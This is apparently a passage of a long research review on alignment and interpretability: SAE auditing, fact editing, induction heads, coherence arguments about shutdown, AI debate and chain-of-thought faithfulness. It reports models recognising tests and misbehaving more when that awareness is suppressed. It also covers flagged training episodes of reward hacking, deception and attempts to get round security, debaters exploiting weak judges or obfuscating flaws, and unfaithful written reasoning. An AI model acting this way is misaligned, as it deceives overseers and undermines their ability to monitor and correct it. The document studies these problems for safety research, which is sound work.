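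The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. The best one had a second language model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Of the other two, one set the first words of the target's answers, and one had the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Without the second model to supply variety, the same techniques did no better than chat.

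SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The most successful activation-based tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, and steering along a direction derived from confessions. Both did worse than the best black-box tools.

This is the most direct test so far of the claim that SAEs excel at discovery, and they did poorly, though the test's design may partly explain why. The SAE tool ran 50 generic questions through the target model, dropped tokens whose most active latents had no common theme, and listed the most active latents for each remaining token. A behaviour that appears only in special situations may not show up in the answers to generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which turned up good evidence often failed to help, because the agent used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or did not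 turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A human expert might have learned more from the same latents.

But the activation oracles also worked from 50 generic questions, and the same agent had to interpret their output. These factors therefore explain only part of the SAE's poor performance. Peng and colleagues could reply that listing latents is only the first step of their procedure, and that the next is to select those that predict some outcome. In the headline study, the researchers had engagement figures for this selection. An auditor has no such data, because nobody has identified the bad behaviour yet. SAEs seem to help with discovery mainly when a measured outcome, or some other contrast, can narrow down thousands of latents.

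### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the monitoring of training

Anthropic had such a contrast when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's 2025 release. The concern was evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the model grew more aware of evaluations during the later stages, and that latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also describes experiments that suppressed the model's representations of being tested, both in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and in longer audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*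 reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

DeepMind's interpretability team later counted this as another case in which SAEs did not beat simple steering, but Hua describes Anthropic's researchers as steering along the SAE latents. Both accounts can be true, because steering along a latent can work without working better than a simpler method. The SAE was arguably more useful earlier, when the researchers wanted to know what had changed during training and had no list of candidates. Once they knew to look for evaluation awareness, they could also find a direction for it without the SAE. This fits the distinction between known and unknown concepts better than the *AuditBench* result does.

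Anthropic continued to use SAEs in 2026. *Section 4b*, in a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the later stages of the model's training. Anthropic had chosen latents for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The system flagged a transcript when the activity of one of these latents passed a 99th-percentile threshold, according to the companion page *White-Box Interpretability*. The flagged episodes included strategic manipulation and attempts to get around security. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest".

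This is a serious use of SAEs in the development of a leading model, though the concepts are known ones, for which probes usually do better. SAEs were probably attractive because one SAE supplies detectors for many concepts without anyone collecting labels for each. Perfect accuracy also matters less here than in a filter that blocks users. A percentile threshold always flags the most extreme cases, whether or not anything is wrong with them, so someone has to read the transcripts anyway. The episodes show that the latents can point reviewers to things worth reading, but not how many bad episodes the system missed or whether a set of probes would have caught more.

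The DeepMind team did not change its mind either. In December 2025 it still considered SAEs powerful for discovery without labels, but recommended building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

### Grouping latents together

One core problem that might have brought DeepMind back is that many concepts may not be single directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examines what an SAE does when a model arranges related concepts along a curve or surface. For example, suppose a model represents compass headings as points on a circle in two dimensions. Four latents, for north, east, south and west, can rebuild any heading perfectly with at most two of them active. An SAE that can activate only one latent at a time needs many more. With 36 latents spaced ten degrees apart, every heading is within five degrees of one of them, and the squared error is at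 most $\sin^2 5^\circ \approx 0.008$ of the total. Both SAEs reconstruct the headings very well, but someone who reads the 36 labels one at a time may never notice the circle.

In real models, Goodfire found something in between, where each latent covers a region of the curve and the regions partly overlap. For temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, one latent covered cold weather at one end of the curve and another covered extreme heat at the other. Goodfire's researchers therefore group latents that tend to be active in related patterns and study the shape each group covers. This method recovered several such structures without labels. The finding also suggests why individual latents can have sensible descriptions and still be a poor guide to what the model represents.

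Goodfire still considers SAEs useful as long as people keep their limits in mind. But it does not think repairing their output afterwards is the most efficient approach, and it is developing new architectures to find these shapes directly.

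## Which other accepted claims have been reopened?

Saliency maps are a cautionary example from image research. Alignment researchers have also reopened three claims in their own field. Two, about how language models store facts and learn from examples, were reopened because of new experiments. The third, about how any competent agent must behave, was reopened because of a problem in the argument for it.

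### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers who wanted to correct a fact inside a language model assumed that they should find the layer that stores it and change the weights there.

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total that later layers take as input.

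Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find out which of these parts matter for a given fact. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
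3. They add the noise again but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

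They tested this by editing one of those MLPs, with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats part of the MLP as a lookup table, a matrix $W$ that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key $k_*$ comes from the activations for "Space Needle". The researchers search for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then change $W$ so that $k_*$ returns it. If all keys have length one, a simplified version of the edited table $\hat{W}$ returns

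$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (k_* \cdot k)(v_* - Wk_*).$$

For the Space Needle's key, $k_* \cdot k = 1$ and the result is $v_*$. A perpendicular key returns the same value as before, and the value for a key whose dot product with $k_*$ is 0.1 shifts by a tenth of the change. The real method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit interference with other facts.

On a standard test, ROME raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. This seemed to show that tracing had told the team where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites more than a dozen earlier studies that had checked their claims about where a model represents something by editing it there. Researchers had thus relied on a link between localization and editing in their methods more than they had argued for it.

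But a successful edit in the suggested place doesn't show that an edit elsewhere would have failed. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing success across layers, but only after averaging over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J already knew. They measured an edit's success by the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

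where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$.

If tracing shows where to edit, then an edit at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, should work best on the facts that tracing locates near layer 6. The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing result for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing to what the layer alone explained.

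The 94.7% probably comes largely from the model's last layer, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to predict. But this doesn't save the claim, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location seems even more likely to matter. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. It did best on a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, but the choice of layer mattered far more even there.

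Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 units in favour of "Seattle" to the running total. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units in favour of "Paris" can outweigh them without changing the weights in those layers. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, there was little reason to expect tracing to identify the best layer for each fact.

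Tracing results failed to show which layer to edit, at least for short factual statements in two models of up to 6 billion parameters. Tracing may still be right about where a model carries information, and ROME still edits facts. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) describes choosing the fifth layer for its edits from tracing results, a year after Hase's team reported evidence against this. Later that year, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* described tracing facts in a two-layer toy model and editing the layer with the higher score. As of 2026, there is still no good reason to choose a layer from tracing results without also trying the others.

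### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good model continues with "small". Researchers call this in-context learning, and for several years the leading explanation was that it came from induction heads, a kind of attention head.

Suppose a story contains "Vex Marlow opened the door" and later the name "Vex" again. An induction head helps the model predict "Marlow", by continuing the pattern

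$$A \; B \; \dots \; A \rightarrow B.$$

An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. When "Vex Marlow" appears in a text, the earlier head records in the activations at "Marlow" that the previous token was "Vex". When the model reaches "Vex" again, the induction head finds that position and raises the probability of "Marlow". Because the two heads match and copy tokens, they work on names the model has never seen before.

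*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. The initial evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as the models got better at using earlier text, and removing the heads made the models worse at it. Other researchers took up the idea, and a 2024 survey, *Large Language Model Safety*, still described induction heads as "believed to be critical" for in-context learning, so the evidence for the earlier consensus does not come only from critics.

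The original measure was the difference between a model's prediction loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. A model that makes good use of context should do better at the 500th. But Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other kinds of head seemed to improve in-context learning by this measure. For example, if damage to a model raises its losses from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.5 and 2.8, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.7, although the model has become worse at both points. The researchers' explanation was that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge and from context, so a model that loses general knowledge has more to gain from context.

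Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured whether models could do tasks from ten examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had described more recently. Function-vector heads produce activations that represent the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average into the model as it processes prompts for the same task in which the example answers have been shuffled, making the examples useless. They score the head by how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

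The study covered 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. Yet the best function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% of all heads, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads, which means disabling them to see what they contribute, therefore also disables some heads that carry function vectors. Researchers can then mistakenly attribute the contribution of those heads to induction.

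In the first round of ablations, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 tasks, though disabling function-vector heads reduced it more. The researchers then disabled induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads alone. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it a lot. The gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, which helps explain why people who studied small models had not noticed a difference.

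I would be wrong to conclude that induction heads do little.

On the older measure, the difference in loss, disabling induction heads mattered more than disabling function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Induction heads also matter for tasks that consist of continuing a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling the induction heads of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced the models' predictions of artificial token sequences to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

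Induction heads may also help models develop function-vector heads. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and the researchers found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that models learn the simple mechanism first and then replace it with a better one. These observations don't show whether the first stage is necessary. Disabling induction heads during training would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

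The original claim was therefore too general. Induction heads exist and work as originally described, but in larger models they are not the main reason a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The newer claim may also prove too general, because the largest models studied have 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the study found that the answer can change greatly with model size.

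### Must a competent agent maximise expected utility?

An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For example, it prefers an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, to a guaranteed 4. Many alignment researchers have argued that any sufficiently competent AI must behave like one, because otherwise others could exploit it. They often went on to argue that such an AI would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

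The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose Rita prefers a red car to a blue one, a blue car to a green one, and a green car to a red one, and will pay €10 to swap her car for one she prefers. She starts with the green car. A dealer swaps it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one. Rita has paid €30 and has the green car again. No set of utilities fits her preferences, because red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red.

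Someone who foresees the whole series of trades might refuse the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson answers this objection with more elaborate money pumps that work on agents with foresight. The case against circular preferences is strong.

Maximising expected utility requires more than avoiding circles, however. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

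- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

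The claim that exploitation enforces all this goes back at least to Steve Omohundro in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to the same conclusion. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), quotes more than a dozen posts and papers that make similar claims. Although Thornley is a critic, his direct quotations are good evidence that the idea was common.

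Rohin Shah had reopened part of the question in 2018. He argued that knowing an agent maximises some utility function tells us almost nothing about what it will do. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history, yet it has no interest in power or survival. A function like this exists for any behaviour, so the theorem alone cannot show that an AI will pursue goals in the world.

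*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes that this is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will. Other defenders argue that if developers reward an AI for results, training will tend to remove habits such as trading in circles, along with any odd preference for doing so. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a premise about training that is not part of the theorem. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that expecting this requires reasons other than the coherence arguments.

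Thornley attacked an earlier step. He found that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that every agent who isn't an expected-utility maximiser risks choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards, as the argument requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding bad strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

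Thornley thinks the argument breaks down at completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from exact indifference, where the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness.

There is a money pump for this too. The agent can either take the egg plus a dollar or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and either egg option, so it might move on and then take the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has passed up the egg plus a dollar, it takes the album. Thornley argues that an agent can always follow this rule without acting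 against any of its preferences if it knows what trades are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences.

Gustafsson would object that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available, and in *Money-Pump Arguments* he argues against avoiding money pumps by sticking to an earlier plan. Thornley replies that this is a claim about what rationality requires. The alignment argument depends on a prediction about what advanced AIs will do, and an AI could easily follow the rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

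One early commenter said the post's title was false, because the cited theorems are real and clearly bear on coherence. The same commenter thought completeness was a reasonable assumption, asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it, and doubted that many people had ever held the strong view the post attacked. Thornley answered that he was also denying the weaker claim that such agents will choose badly in at least one situation. The dispute over the title is largely about definitions, but the request for an example was fair.

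Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Such an agent would have a preferential gap between being shut down today and being shut down next week. With some further conditions, he proves that it would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of time before shutdown is, and argues that it would be useful without resisting shutdown. The proof cannot show that training will produce such an agent, but if training did, the agent's incomplete preferences would be an advantage.

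Experiments on language models have since added another kind of evidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews one study that found GPT-3.5's spending choices highly but imperfectly consistent, and another that found fewer departures from rational choice in later generations of models. A 2025 study found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms. These results fit Grace's idea of a force towards coherence fairly well, but they don't show that a competent agent has to become coherent. The claim fails as a theorem but remains open as a forecast about the AI systems people are likely to build.

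### What each claim overextended

All three claims were based on results that still stand. ROME edits facts, induction heads continue repeated sequences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is true. But researchers concluded too much from them. In factual editing, they inferred where to change information in a model from where the model carries it. With induction heads, they generalised from small models and one measure to in-context learning as a whole. With coherence, they applied a theorem about agents that satisfy its axioms to every agent that avoids exploitation.

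Some of these mistakes were easier to catch than others. Meng and colleagues had both tracing and ROME in 2022, so anyone with their code could have compared the two fact by fact. Checking the coherence theorems required only a careful reading of their assumptions, yet Thornley says the error went uncorrected for more than a decade. The limits of induction heads were harder to see, because the rival explanation came later and little in the smallest models suggested it was needed.

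## Have rejected approaches been revived?

Researchers can give up on ideas too early as well as accept claims too readily. The most likely examples in alignment research are debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. The field never rejected either outright, but both looked less promising after a few discouraging studies and then recovered. Results from 2026, however, have weakened the case for relying on written reasoning.

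### How debate should favour the truth

Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed to help the judges by having two equally capable systems argue. Each system answers a question, and the two take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that system.

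In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh each point once somebody raises it. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

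Debaters could also settle questions that are far too big for the judge to work through alone. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 170. She then has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about forty rounds.

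Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. They called this an analogy and wrote that debate between real systems would need extensive testing before anyone could trust it. In their small experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

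### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. For very large ranges, he couldn't find out with any practical amount of computing, but the proof assumes that he knows. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020 a way for a dishonest debater to exploit this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

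Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because dividing $2^{n-1}$ by an odd prime $n$ always leaves a remainder of 1. For $n = 91$ the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the remainder doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. Bob could find those by trial and error, but for a 600-digit number he may have no practical way to find the factors. Alice can therefore split her claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value $X$ and that it has none from $X$ up to the number's square root. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he can't tell which.

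In this case Bob could still win by showing the judge his test. Arguments about messier subjects can hide a flaw just as well, and Bob may have no such test for them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20. She has a 2% chance of finding the false step. Otherwise she sees 20 true steps, just as she would if the argument were sound. Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument too.

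Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that arguments of this kind emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments. They take this as a sign that debaters may drift towards obfuscation in some settings.

### From reading tests without an effect to reading tests with one

Early experiments on reading comprehension gave a simpler reason for doubt, because the arguments didn't help. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about short stories. They recruited 194 people to choose between the answers after at most 90 seconds with the story. People did better when they also saw short passages the writers had picked out, but adding the writers' arguments didn't improve their results further.

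The team suspected that judges also needed to see counter-arguments. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added these and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

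In both studies the judges could look at the story, if only briefly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let judges see only short extracts, which the debaters quoted and software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

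In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and also tried language models as judges. They had each debater write 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People with brief access to the story | 72.2% | not tested | 74.8% |
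| Michael and colleagues | People without the story | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models without the story | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Comparing debate with a baseline of no arguments overstates the benefit of debate. Khan's unaided judges saw only the question and the two answers, whereas debate judges also saw genuine quotations, and Parrish and colleagues had found that selected passages help on their own. Consultancy judges saw quotations too, so the gap between consultancy and debate better measures what an opponent adds. That gap is 10 percentage points for human judges and 22 for language-model judges.

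Khan and colleagues also tested the central claim more directly by making the debaters more persuasive. Judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved faster at defending the right answer than at defending the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Lying seems to be harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions that a well-chosen quotation can answer.

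These studies are evidence against the objection that arguments don't help people, but partly because they tested a different question. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help people who can consult the evidence, while the later teams tested people who can't, which is closer to the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that Michael's team attributed the different result to the wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, along with longer debates and judges who could ask questions.

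Better debaters probably mattered too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues got their result a few months later, using a newer version of GPT-4 and selecting persuasive arguments.

### A way round obfuscation

None of the reading experiments dealt with obfuscated arguments, because a debater who can quote the story rarely needs a very long argument. Addressing that problem required new rules for the debate.

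Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses far more (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain every part of the code in detail, whereas the original appeal of the approach was that a debate could focus on one small part.

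The 2025 protocol keeps the debate short by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives each smaller claim a probability, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. To beat him, she has to show either that one of these probabilities is too high or that one is too low, which she can't do reliably unless she knows where the factors are. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computing as she does.

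The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps and fails if any one of them is false. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. If Bob claims the chance is only 99.9% per step, the figure drops to $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. Alice would have to prove that he is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point on a typical step. The protocol therefore works only for questions that have at least one stable argument, meaning one that doesn't depend on such tiny differences, and it rejects the rest. Rejecting them is a safe way to fail, but it is not clear how many important questions have stable arguments.

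This result also had to be reopened, because an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. The theorem now answers the obfuscation problem for idealised debaters on questions with stable arguments, but it doesn't establish whether training would lead real models to play this way.

### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

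An AI may have an advantage over its supervisor because it has read something the supervisor hasn't or because it reasons better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the adviser is wrong half the time by design.

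They also let the systems choose which answer to defend. When a system chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the mistake in a debate than in a consultancy. This matters for training, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes would reinforce them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It describes debates about code and logic problems in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. These debates helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This finding favours short debates, which take less compute, but it fits poorly with the original theory, which relied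 on a long exchange to narrow the dispute.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judges most need help, so debate may not always be the best way to inform them.

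The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), went back to human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

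This is the most relevant kind of test, with human judges, AI debaters and no hidden text, but the effect is less impressive than it sounds. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and about half the improvement only brought them up to that level. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a nine-point gap between the final scores could easily arise by chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical support for this.

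Language models were unreliable judges in the same study. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the second change was not quite statistically significant. When several similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority switched answers more often if they had started out right than if they had started out wrong. This counts against the idea that truth has the advantage, although the pattern reversed when the judges were more varied.

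Most of these experiments use debate only to help a judge with a particular answer, but Irving and colleagues wanted to train models with it. Evidence on training has started to appear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They cite another, led by Zachary Kenton, as the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than a standard method in which an AI gives the feedback.

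### Was debate ever rejected?

The researchers who published negative results on debate in 2022 did not give up on it. Parrish and colleagues wrote that their first study was not strong evidence against the broad usefulness of debate, and suggested trying more turns. After their second study, they concluded more firmly that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but still thought it might help with highly technical tasks. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both papers, also worked on the positive studies by Michael's and Khan's teams. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he presented debate between AIs with a human moderator as his group's main approach.

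Theorists kept working on debate too, and Irving co-wrote both of the papers that changed the rules. Experiments with AI debaters took longer because dialogue systems in 2018 were, as Irving and colleagues noted, far from human performance, so nobody could have run Khan's experiment then. Debate therefore seems to have had to wait for capable models and suffered some setbacks, but there is little sign that the field had ruled it out.

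Debate's revival had several causes. The first clearly positive result on the reading task came from a changed test with human debaters, so better AI cannot explain it. More capable models then made it possible to automate the debaters, and new theoretical work addressed part of the obfuscation problem. The objection answered least well so far is that debate may not help when the judge can already see all the evidence.

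### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. This text can read like an explanation of the answer, and researchers call it faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached that answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found a simple way to detect unfaithful chains of thought. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. For example, if A is the correct option in every worked example, a model may pick A for the next question too. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

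In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. If a model gives the same answer without the text, the text probably didn't produce it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain of thought more than smaller and larger models in the same family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. This suggested that written reasoning might become less faithful as models grew. But the measure has an obvious weakness, because a model that can already name the capital of France will answer "Paris" with or without a chain of thought, and this lowers its measured faithfulness.

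In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to extend this kind of work to newer reasoning models. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the prompt includes a hint that C is correct. Its chain of thought counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint. If hints change 40 answers and 12 of the chains of thought mention them, the score is 30%. Low scores on tests of this kind led many people to distrust written reasoning.

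Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts an incomplete account as a false one. A model's computation involves a great many numbers, so any readable summary has to leave something out. When they applied other measures to the chains of thought that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, many passed, including more than half for some models. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget.

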